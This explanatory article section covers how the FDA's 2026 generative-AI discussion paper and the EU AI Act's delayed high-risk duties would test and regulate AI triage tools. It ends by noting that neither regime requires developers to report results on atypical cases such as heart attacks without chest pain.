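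In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the proposed tests, including several for triage that would measure how soon a system recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, whether it reassures people too readily, and whether it sends too many or too few of them to urgent care. The FDA paper treats advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain as high risk, and Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such advice less directive. After running these tests, developers could confirm the results with real patients' records or a silent trial.

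None of this is a requirement yet. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that in its discussion paper the FDA asks for views on sample sizes and doesn't explain how developers should derive their pass marks. The paper also doesn't settle which chatbots are devices. Covington (2026), in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, writes that formal policy could take months or years. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the FDA had received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*.

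### The EU's delayed duties

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Those laws include the one on medical devices, so some triage tools may fall into both categories. Their developers would be safer planning for the earlier date.

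Neither the US guidance nor the AI Act specifically requires results on atypical cases. The Act calls for representative test data and thresholds set in advance. The FDA guidance recommends that developers who want their software to stay outside device regulation disclose any groups in which its performance is untested or highly variable. The tests in the discussion paper would compare subgroups by demographics, dialect, accent and literacy. A developer could report good results for every subgroup even if the system misses most heart attacks without chest pain, because such heart attacks occur in all the subgroups. For now, a hospital that wants results on atypical cases has to ask for them in its contract with the developer.
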